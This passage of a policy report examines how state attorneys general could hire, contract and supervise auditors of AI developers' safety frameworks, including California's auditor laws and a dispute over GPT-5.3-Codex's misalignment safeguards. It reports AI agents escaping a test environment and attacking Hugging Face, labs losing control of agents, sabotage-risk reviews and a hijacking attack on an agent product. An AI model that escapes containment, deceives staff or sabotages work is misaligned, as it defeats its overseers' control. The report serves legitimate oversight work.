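States have also hired private auditors on contingency fees, paying them a share of the money they find. Companies must hand over unclaimed property, such as uncashed pay cheques, to the state, and several states have hired firms on these terms to look for it. The arrangement appeals to offices with small budgets because the state pays nothing in advance.

*Temple-Inland v. Cook*, a 2016 decision of the federal district court in Delaware, illustrates the danger. Delaware's contractor examined Temple-Inland, a packaging company incorporated there, for years as far back as 1986. The company no longer had records for many of those years, so the contractor estimated what it owed by projecting a sample from later years backwards, and the state demanded about $1.4 million. The judge wrote that Delaware's practices together amounted to a game of "gotcha" that "shocks the conscience",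 and held that they violated the company's right to due process. The state had waited 22 years to audit the company, had not properly warned companies to keep old records, and had used a method that carried over features of the sample that increased the debt but ignored those that reduced it.

An auditor who earns a percentage has a reason to prefer whichever method finds more, although the ruling did not forbid contingency fees and does not prove that the fee caused the contractor's choices. In the hacking example, suppose the attorney general paid a firm 15% of any penalty, and a court could impose up to $1 million per violation. The firm could earn up to $150,000 if it called the five missing exercises one violation, up to $750,000 if it called them five, and nothing if it concluded that the framework's wording allowed the company to skip them. The company's lawyers would present these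 figures to a jury.

California's Supreme Court has set limits on a similar arrangement for lawyers. In a 1985 case, *People ex rel. Clancy v. Superior Court*, a city had hired a private lawyer to close an adult bookstore as a public nuisance, at $60 an hour if the city won and $30 if it lost. The court disqualified him, because a lawyer who uses the government's power in such a case has to be neutral. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), it allowed several cities and counties to use contingency-fee lawyers against former makers of lead paint, on strict conditions:

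- Government lawyers keep complete control of the case and can veto any decision by the private lawyers.
- A senior government lawyer is personally involved in supervising the case.
- Only government lawyers can decide whether to settle, and the defendants may contact them directly.

The court was partly reassured that the paint companies no longer sold lead paint, so losing the case would not shut down a current business. A suit to stop a developer from offering its main model would be closer to the bookstore case. The rule governs lawyers, and no California court seems to have applied it to AI auditors. But an auditor's findings may determine whether the state sues, so an attorney general would be wise to meet the same conditions and pay the auditor a fee that does not depend on the outcome.

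### California's registered auditors

California now regulates AI auditors directly, under two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors to register, and SB 813 creates a further, voluntary status called "independent verification organization".

Starting in January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering or conducting a "covered" AI audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer followed its safety framework probably qualifies, but a laboratory that only measured a model's hacking ability might not need to register. An auditor may not seek or negotiate for a job with a company while taking part in its audit, and may not audit a company in which it has an interest that would reasonably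 be expected to impair its objectivity. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarizes the enacted law.

According to a legal summary on Mondaq, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or use anyone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. They must describe the limits of each audit in the report, and keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Licensed accountants in good standing count as meeting some of the independence and reporting rules. That may be reasonable for their shareholdings and fees, but ordinary accounting rules were not written to cover free AI credits.

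The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators weakened this rule. The summary of the enacted version mentions only a ban during the audit, so an auditor could apparently give a developer a favourable report and then immediately apply for a job there.

In California, a registered auditor also has to give the audited company a report. The law defines an auditor as someone who audits on behalf of a third party, which could include the state. If so, a firm that the attorney general hired to check a developer's controls might have to tell the developer what it found, perhaps before the office had decided whether to sue. The office could try to avoid this by hiring the firm as an expert for an investigation, but it would be better for the legislature to add an exception.

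#### Independent verification organizations

SB 813 lets the Government Operations Agency designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider an applicant's staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence, and must set up procedures for suspending or ending a designation. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer may pay a designated auditor "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that depend on the result. Each designated auditor sends the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The law does not require developers to hire a designated auditor, and it does not entitle the attorney general to an auditor's findings about any developer.

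An earlier version of SB 813 would have given the attorney general a central role. According to a summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated the private organizations for renewable three-year terms, set their minimum requirements and conflict-of-interest rules, and charged them fees. If a developer with a certified model was sued over injury or property damage, it would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the injured person rebutted that presumption. A later version replaced the attorney general with a new state commission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records that the attorney general would have had one of the commission's seven seats. Legislators later dropped both the commission and the presumption.

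The remaining sentence provides that, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone performed an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but acknowledges that the meaning is unclear. The wording does not require the audit to have a good result. A developer could cite an audit as a sign of care, but an injured person could also cite it if the developer ignored its warnings.

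This sentence should matter less to an attorney general than to injured customers, because it does not seem to apply when the office sues a developer for breaking its framework, which the office can do even if nobody was harmed. The sentence still gives companies a reason to buy the cheapest audit that meets the standard. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

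### Verifiers inside the company

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). In it, he directed the Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and to set up the auditor register by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. Auditors may therefore be able to register more than a year before they have to. He also asked for recommendations by mid-November on whether to require large developers to have designated verification organizations on site for periodic audits, and whether these organizations should verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

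An on-site verifier could prevent some violations rather than discover them later. In the hacking example, a verifier sitting with the testing team would probably have noticed that the team had finished only fifteen exercises, and could have said so before the release. The verifier would also see the model before anyone tidied the records.

People who work beside a company's staff every day may start to see things as the company does. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has long kept examiners inside the largest banks it supervises. An internal review in 2009, led by the Columbia University professor David Beim, found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Replacing a third of the on-site team every year would reduce this risk, but the team would lose people just as they learned how the company worked.

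Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside evaluators voluntarily, but CNBC notes that the evaluators' funding, access and reporting lines remain unsettled. Under a voluntary arrangement, these evaluators are still developer-retained auditors, even if they work on site, and the company could end the arrangement if it became uncomfortable.

The recommendations Newsom had ordered appeared in November 2026. They would make verification mandatory and continuous, and replace the voluntary designation with a licence the state could revoke. The four outside experts who advised on them were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The most important proposal for auditors' independence, among those CalMatters lists, is that the state consider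 assigning evaluations to auditors itself. This is close to the Gujarat design. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, for a similar reason.

Verification organizations would also have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A bill would have to specify whether those regulators include the attorney general. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, and legislators could not introduce new bills before 7 December.

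### Choosing and supervising a firm

Until the law changes, an attorney general who wants a state-contracted auditor has to hire one through ordinary procurement. California generally expects civil servants to do the state's work, but allows outside contracts for specialised services that they cannot provide. An office with one or two engineers could probably justify contracting out large adversarial tests, but it might struggle to justify contracting out a records check that its own auditors could do.

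Giving every bidder the same sample task is a better way to choose a firm than comparing prices, because the cheapest bid may leave out the difficult tests. The office could invent a set of test logs, plant ten errors in it, and give each firm two days to find them. It might then award 60 points out of 100 for the sample task, 30 for the proposed team and 10 for price. A firm that claims to have expert staff should have to name them and promise that they will do the work.

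During the audit, the office's own engineer should approve the test plan, see raw results as the firm produces them, and agree in writing to any change of scope. Otherwise, the office learns what the firm did only from the final report. The engineer should not tell the firm what result to expect.

### Terms for the contract

The state could pay the firm a fixed fee for each audit, which would be $960,000 for the starting estimate of 96 person-weeks at an assumed price of $10,000 a week. The contract could split that sum into payments for the plan, the fieldwork and the report, due whatever the firm finds, with a reserve of perhaps $150,000 for extra tests that only the state can order. A firm on a fixed fee can increase its profit by doing less work, so the contract also has to set a minimum amount of testing. If the law lets the state charge the developer, the state should still pay the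 firm itself and collect from the developer separately.

The audit firm should disclose all income, free computing and model access it has received from any large developer in the past three years. Each team member should disclose shares, options, former jobs and current job applications. Both must keep reporting changes after the contract is signed, perhaps within five days. The attorney general should decide whether a conflict disqualifies someone.

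**Later employment.** A contract clause that bars the firm's staff from joining the developer for a year may be unenforceable in California, where state law voids most agreements that stop people from practising their profession. The state's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2008 to a former manager at Arthur Andersen. A statute could impose the ban, as the earlier version of AB 1405 would have done. A contract can instead require the firm to report any such move immediately and let the office have someone else recheck that person's work at the firm's expense. The office might also exclude the firm from later audits of the same developer, but it should keep this optional, because otherwise a developer could get rid of a strict auditor by hiring one of the auditor's engineers.

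Under California's accountancy law, an accountant's working papers belong to the accountant unless the contract provides otherwise. The contract therefore needs to give the attorney general ownership of the working papers, including notes, test code, raw outputs and failed runs. The firm should deliver them at each stage of the work so that, if it closed or withdrew halfway through, another firm could continue without starting again.

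**Confidentiality.** The firm and each member of its team should promise to use the developer's information only for the audit, keep it on approved machines and return or destroy it afterwards. The 2025 version of AB 1405 has a useful list of exceptions, including court-enforceable subpoenas and official inquiries by a state or federal regulator. The contract should also protect staff who report misconduct by the firm. There is less reason to keep findings secret if they don't reveal trade secrets or dangerous technical details. Anthropic's proposal for a national law, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would generally let evaluators publish their concerns, including about how the developer behaved during the review. A state investigation may require the firm to stay silent for longer, but the contract can set a date or event after which it may speak.

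An audit firm should agree in advance that another team may repeat any of its work, and should record its methods in enough detail to make that possible. The firm should not learn which findings the attorney general's office has selected for repeat checks until it has submitted all of them. If the second team gets a different result, both should explain the difference in writing before the office relies on either result. A firm that made an honest mistake should correct it without charge. If a firm fabricated findings, the office should end the contract and require repayment.

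**Control of conclusions.** The attorney general has to decide whether the facts amount to a violation and what to do about it, but the contract should leave the factual findings to the firm. Otherwise the developer will argue that a prosecutor wrote the audit. The firm might report, for example, that it found records of fifteen exercises out of twenty and explain how it looked for the others. It signs that part of the report. The attorney general may question the findings, ask for more work or disagree in a separate document, but may not change them. The firm keeps every draft and notes who asked for each change and why, so that a judge can see whether the state or the developer tried to influence the result.

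## Choosing what to audit and against which criteria

Before an attorney general's office signs a contract with an audit firm, it has to decide what the firm should examine. OpenAI's framework alone is about twenty pages long and contains dozens of promises. An office with a few specialists can check only a handful of those promises a year, for perhaps one or two models per developer.

### What prompts an audit

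Incidents have prompted most of the action so far. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, attorneys general from several states wrote to the company in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). California opened a formal investigation in September. It then served a subpoena covering cybersecurity incidents more broadly, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November it sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI broke its safety framework.

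The multistate letter cites press reports for its account of the escape. An office that waited for incident reports under the frontier laws might have waited a long time, because those laws require a report of a loss of control only if somebody is hurt. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the attorney general's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. Many of those events may not have been reportable. A company also cannot report what it has not noticed, and a Reuters article cited in the letter says OpenAI took about a week to notice the attack.

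Tips from employees can come earlier. In September 2026 New York's attorney general issued an alert asking workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal. RAISE was not yet in force, so the office also relied on the state's data-security law, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its general civil powers, according to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq. But employees report only what they see and believe to be wrong. If a company never built the monitoring it promised, there may be no employee whose job would reveal the gap. Staff who accept the company's reading of a clause will see nothing to report. In a small team, managers may also be able to guess who complained.

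Changes to a framework are easy to monitor because companies have to publish any material change. The office can compare the old and new versions and, if the company has removed a promise, ask what happened shortly before. It will soon have a chance to do this, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Comparing versions won't show when a company reinterprets its framework without changing the text.

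A major release brings new test results and claims to check, but the company decides what counts as a new model. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, suspects that users had been running an unannounced model in the meantime. An attorney general's office that waits for announcements before auditing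 will also miss models that a company uses only internally.

Random selection is the only one of these methods that reaches matters nobody has complained about or announced. Suppose five developers between them make thirty significant releases and updates a year, and the office draws three by lot. If the developers skipped a test in one of the thirty, the office has a 10% chance of drawing it. If they skipped tests in six, the chance of drawing at least one is about 50%. Choosing by lot would also make it harder for a company to call an audit retaliation. In New York, where courts have asked for some factual basis before an investigation, the office might start a random check with public documents and demand records only if something looks wrong.

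At the start of the year, a small office could reserve perhaps a quarter of its audit time for random checks. Otherwise, incidents and tips will probably use up all its audit time.

### From a promise to an audit question

The auditor needs to know which document binds the company. Some developers publish more than one safety policy, and it isn't always clear which one state law requires them to follow. Fortune's reporting on OpenAI illustrates the confusion. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the company's commitments as legally binding in California. Five months later, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) called the same framework voluntary. An auditor should ask the company to confirm in writing which document and version applied on the date in question.

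The auditor can then turn each chosen clause into a question with a definite answer. The table does this for the hypothetical company's rule that it will hold back a release if the model scores ten or more on the twenty hacking exercises.

| Part | For the twenty exercises |
|---|---|
| **Question** | Did staff run all twenty exercises on every new frontier model before release? |
| **Criterion** | The clause as it stood on each model's release date |
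| **Evidence required** | Original test logs, the identifier of the version tested, and the dated approval of the release; a summary written later is not enough |
| **Period** | Releases from 1 January to 31 December 2028, including tests done earlier on those models |
| **A deviation is material if** | The missing exercises could have changed the release decision, the company said it had run them all, or the same lapse affected more than one model |

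Suppose the company ran fifteen exercises and the model completed four. Completing all five of the exercises the company didn't run would have brought the total to only nine, so the company's rule would still have allowed the release. If the model had completed seven of the fifteen, the other five could have brought the total to twelve. The deviation would then be material, because the company released a model that its own rule might have held back.

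Illinois requires the developer's auditor to identify "material deviations", according to the law firm Cooley (2026), so a rule like this would decide what goes into the report there. For an attorney general, it is mainly a way to set priorities, because the lapse violates the framework even when it is harmless. The office should set the rule before anyone opens the logs. Otherwise the company will argue that the state chose the rule to fit its findings.

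### Promises that resist checking

Few real clauses are as clear-cut as the one about twenty exercises. The table sorts some clauses from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), under which an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends whether to release a model.

| Promise | Type | What an auditor could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Every covered model goes through a set of automated tests before deployment, and the group receives the results | Checkable | Whether the tests ran and the group had the results in time |
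| The company reviews the framework at least once a year | Checkable | Whether it carried out a review within the year |
| Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Vague | What evidence the group had, but not whether the risk was low enough |
| Development halts if a model can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" well-defended critical systems | Vague | What the model did, but not whether that was enough |
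| Outsiders test a model if the company "deem[s]" it necessary and testing is "available and feasible" | Left to the company | Whether anyone considered it |
| Company leaders make the final decision and may accept any remaining risk | Left to the company | Who decided, when, and on what advice |

The clause on halting development became important after the attack on Hugging Face. Several safety advocates told Nolan that the models involved appeared to have reached the level at which the clause applies, which OpenAI calls "Critical". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed but acknowledged that the flaws the models exploited might not cover "all severity levels". An auditor with every log from the attack would still have to determine whether they did.

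Clauses that leave the decision to the company still give an auditor something to check, because OpenAI also promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. The framework would allow leaders to release a model against the group's advice, but the advice should be on file. If there is no record that the group considered the model at all, OpenAI has deviated from that promise.

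A numerical limit makes a promise easier to check, though a company can still dispute when the limit applies. According to Gallagher, xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. An auditor could confirm the score in minutes, but would then have to check whether the published clause contained such an exception.

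### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework required for such a model, and so may have violated California's SB 53. OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

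These safeguards are meant to stop a model that acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. They are separate from the safeguards against hackers misusing the model, which OpenAI described at length when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

#### What the clause requires

The argument is about one row of a table in the framework. The safeguards column lists what OpenAI must do when a model has High cybersecurity capability. It includes safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. In the adjacent column on risks, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around OpenAI's technical controls could undermine the company's management of all other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as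 a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project reads the safeguards column as requiring safeguards for any model with High capability. OpenAI argues that the condition in the risk column applies to the safeguards as well. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

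The rest of the framework does not settle the matter. Its entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any tracked category. This could apply to every such model or, because the entry is about long-range autonomy, only to those that also have long-range autonomy.

The two sides are closer than their statements suggest, because an appendix lets OpenAI meet the misalignment standard by showing that a model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. Even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have complied without adding new controls if it had good evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The readings differ when the model's autonomy is uncertain. OpenAI's reading requires misalignment safeguards only if the model has long-range autonomy, while the Midas Project's requires them unless OpenAI can show that the model is not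 autonomous enough to be dangerous.

OpenAI was not in a strong position to show this because, as it acknowledged in the system card, it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. The card's other results were mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But it failed some of the hardest scenarios and solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, a security company.

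OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but it did not take the same precaution for autonomy, which it could not measure well. This difference is not necessarily a breach, since the framework leaves much of this to the company's judgement.

#### What records could settle

An auditor with access to OpenAI's files could answer several of the disputed questions, though not the main one.

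| Question | Where to look | Would records settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI prepare a report on misalignment safeguards? | Safety Advisory Group files | Yes |
| Did the group decide before release that the model lacked long-range autonomy? | Minutes and test results | Yes |
| Was internal use "large-scale"? | Usage logs | Only the amount of use; the framework gives no figure |
| When did OpenAI adopt its reading of the clause? | Drafts of the framework, launch plans, messages | Probably |
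| Were the substitute tests good enough? | Test designs and outside experts | No |
| Did the clause require safeguards without long-range autonomy? | The text, and finally a court | No |

OpenAI monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote in the system card that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. An auditor would still need to check whether OpenAI had any other safeguards in place.

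The most useful thing to find out may be when OpenAI adopted its reading. The company's explanation would be much more believable if a planning document from 2025 already tied the safeguards to long-range autonomy, and much less believable if staff had started a misalignment report and managers dropped it days before the launch. A court might give some weight to how the company understood its promise before the launch gave it a reason to favor this reading.

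The auditor should report a finding under each reading rather than base the whole report on one. It could report that, on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI deviated from its framework unless the company had adequate evidence that the model lacked autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, there was no deviation, provided the group had reached its decision before release. The attorney general could then decide which reading to defend in court. If the court rejected OpenAI's reading, SB 53's good-faith exception would not necessarily protect the company, because the exception covers misleading statements, not failures to follow a framework.

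California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether the office was investigating, and no public decision has settled who was right. Johnston raised the allegation again after the attack on Hugging Face, noting that the models involved had reportedly worked on their own for days. Those were GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, and an unreleased one, so the attack is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has since extended its monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools. This does not show what it did at the time, so an audit question needs to cover a fixed period.

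### The objection that no standards exist

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, opposed the Illinois audit requirement, arguing that nobody could meet it. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In testimony to legislators, NetChoice (2026) called this a mandate for "nonexistent infrastructure", and in a letter asking for a veto, NetChoice (2026) added that "the obligations are undefined". Other industry groups made similar complaints, including the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which wanted Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do, according to the law firm Akerman. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to pay for such audits, supported the bill.

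The objection conflates the rules for how an auditor works with the rules for what a company must achieve. American accountants already have general standards for examining subjects other than financial accounts. These standards cover matters such as evidence, documentation and independence, and they work as well for a release approval as for an invoice. But NetChoice is right that the field lacks agreement on technical matters, such as how hard a hacking test should be or how much remaining risk is acceptable.

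When a company has made a specific commitment, such as the twenty exercises, supporters of audits can reasonably argue that the auditor needs no outside standard. The company chose the number, so it can hardly complain that the obligation is undefined. This argument is poor for much of OpenAI's framework, because the accountants' standards require criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. An accountant who follows them should not give an opinion on whether a company "sufficiently minimized" a risk unless the company has defined what would be sufficient. Similarly, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* says no one can meaningfully audit a developer's promise that it "may also solicit" outside expertise.

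Auditing companies against their own promises also favours those that promise less. Suppose one company promises twenty exercises and runs nineteen, while another promises to "consider cyber risk" and runs three. The auditor reports a deviation only at the first company, although it did far more testing. Because only the first company risks a penalty, it has a reason to make its promise vaguer the next year.

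The Midas Project argues that this has already happened at Anthropic. The company's detailed Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to specific safeguards if a model reached certain capabilities. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to satisfy the law. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against that document because it was "designed to be easy to pass". This is a critic's view of Anthropic's motives, but any company would have a reason to make such a document easy to pass.

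Precise promises can also give developers an incentive to conclude that a model falls below a threshold, and an auditor should look for signs of this. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because finding that they had them could force a costly slowdown. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, an auditor should spend more time on a decision that a model falls below a threshold than on most others, because it can remove every safeguard that depends on it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, much depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy.

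The obvious remedy is for someone other than the company to write the standards. Gallagher points to financial reporting, where an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Both could be right. A legislature may be unable to write a good test for hacking ability, but it could still require each company to state which test it uses and what result would stop a release.

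Illinois has reduced the problem slightly. Its auditors must also assess a developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains. A company with vague promises could still receive an unfavourable report if nobody was in charge of keeping them. The NYU centre recommends guidance from the state's emergency management agency, which would help because the law does not define "internal controls".

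An attorney general can address vague promises without waiting for new standards by writing to each developer to ask how it interprets its unclear clauses. The office could ask, for example, how many users make a deployment "large-scale" or which test shows that a model lacks autonomy. The frontier laws do not oblige the company to answer. If it does, it commits itself to an interpretation before it knows which one will suit it, and the rule against misleading statements may cover the answer. If it refuses, the office could examine whether the framework describes how the company sets and assesses its thresholds, as the law requires. A framework that mentions thresholds but contains none might not meet that duty, although no court has decided the question.

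The office's choice of cases will also affect what companies write in their frameworks. Lawsuits over precise promises are the easiest to win, but if the office brings only those, companies with vague frameworks will have little reason to make them more precise. The office could be lenient when a company falls slightly short of a demanding promise and promptly corrects the lapse, and use the time saved on companies whose frameworks it cannot yet check.

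## Access to records, staff and models

An auditor mostly needs the hypothetical company's files to check whether it ran all twenty of its hacking exercises. The auditor has to use the model to judge whether its safeguards would stop an attacker. The auditor also has to look for material the company did not offer, to be reasonably sure that it has not left a more dangerous model out of the audit. The office should know which of these questions it wants answered before it asks for access.

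### Was the process followed?

The auditor should start with the original test logs, because a later summary may omit failed or unfinished runs. Each log entry should list the exercise, start and end times, result and model version.

The model's version history is also important because it should show whether the company released the same version its staff tested. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Release checklists and meeting minutes show who approved the release and which test results they had seen.

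Internal messages can contradict the other records. The minutes might record that testing was complete, while an engineer wrote the same morning that the team would do the last five exercises after the launch. An auditor can also repeat some of the testing, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. If the log shows that the model failed five exercises, and supposedly the same checkpoint now completes four of them, then probably the log is wrong, the test set-up is flawed or the checkpoint is a different one.

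Even a document that a company wrote to justify itself is useful to a reviewer who gets the full text. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work inside the company. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report and published both reviews. In May, a separate review by METR (2026) found that a section of another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about how people used Anthropic's models, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. A careful reviewer can find flaws like these without access to a model, but would need the individual responses to check that the company carried out the survey as described.

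Records also take time to read. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An attorney general can avoid the six-day limit by demanding copies, but an office of ten people would still do better to ask for an index first and then choose what to read.

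#### Talking to staff alone

Staff know things that are not in the records, such as which test everyone treats as a formality. Interviews "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She was criticising OpenAI's terms for admitting outside assessors. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also said that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

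An auditor checking compliance should not accept terms like these. An employee who knew about the five missing exercises could not tell the auditor without the company finding out. CNBC reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputes his account of the dismissals, but employees who believe him will say less.

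An attorney general can compel testimony, but a company lawyer will often sit beside the witness. Rules of professional conduct also limit how far the state's lawyers can question managers without the company's lawyers, though the rules make some allowance for government investigations. The office could ask the company to confirm in writing that staff may meet the auditors alone and need not report what they said. It could also interview everyone on the testing team, perhaps a dozen people, so that managers cannot tell who raised a problem.

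### Do the safeguards work?

With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer does. If the auditor asks for attack code in a thousand different ways and is refused every time, the model may still be able to write it, because a separate filter may have blocked the requests. That ability matters if somebody steals the weights, or if the company's own staff use the model without the filter.

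Grey-box access adds some internal information. For example, the auditor might be able to switch off the filters or read the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes before answering. If the model now attempts the hacking exercises and fails, and the trace contains no sign of the necessary technique, the auditor might conclude that the model lacks the ability. That conclusion could also be false, because fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) sometimes brings out an ability that ordinary prompts do not.

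White-box access lets the auditor work with the weights, fine-tune the model and study its internal activity as it runs. Even then, failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it, because researchers can interpret only some of what happens inside a large model.

People use labels such as "black-box" loosely. Brundage and colleagues call the access at their lowest assurance level black-box, although it includes reasoning traces and the option of switching off filters. A contract or court order should therefore list each kind of access the auditor will get.

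*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a January 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and co-authors, argues that auditors who can use a model's internals can attack it more effectively, explain its failures better and fine-tune it. It also argues that auditors should see "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, code and the developer's own test results, which helps them decide what to test. At the time, most outside evaluators could only give a model inputs and observe its outputs.

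Developers have since given some outsiders more access. OpenAI lifted some protections on model variants for the UK AI Security Institute and let its testers see the reasoning of monitoring models, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their reasoning traces for a report on the risks of AI agents inside companies. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report.

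The time testers have can matter as much as the depth of their access. OpenAI gave testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. This helped them understand the product's design, and in 2025 they found two flaws in it. They first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They would have underestimated the danger if they had stopped at their first result.

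An auditor should test the model both without its safeguards and in the form customers use. Testing without safeguards shows what behavior they need to prevent, but not whether they prevent it. The customer's version also includes hidden instructions, filters, tools and software that selects which model answers. A developer can change any of these within hours, so the auditor should record the tested settings in the report and limit the conclusion to those settings.

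All this testing takes computing power. Suppose the auditor runs twenty exercises ten times each on three versions of a model: the customer's version, one without filters, and one that the auditor has fine-tuned. If each of those 600 attempts costs $40 in computing, the total is $24,000. A determined attacker would let the model work for much longer. Using ten times the computing per attempt would raise the cost to $240,000, more than twice the illustrative computing budget per developer. An auditor who cuts the attempts short to save money may conclude that a model is safe when it failed the exercises only because it had too little computing.

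### Is the evidence complete?

A developer usually has many models, and the one it sells may be the best behaved. An auditor can correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but miss an internal research model with more freedom and fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness".

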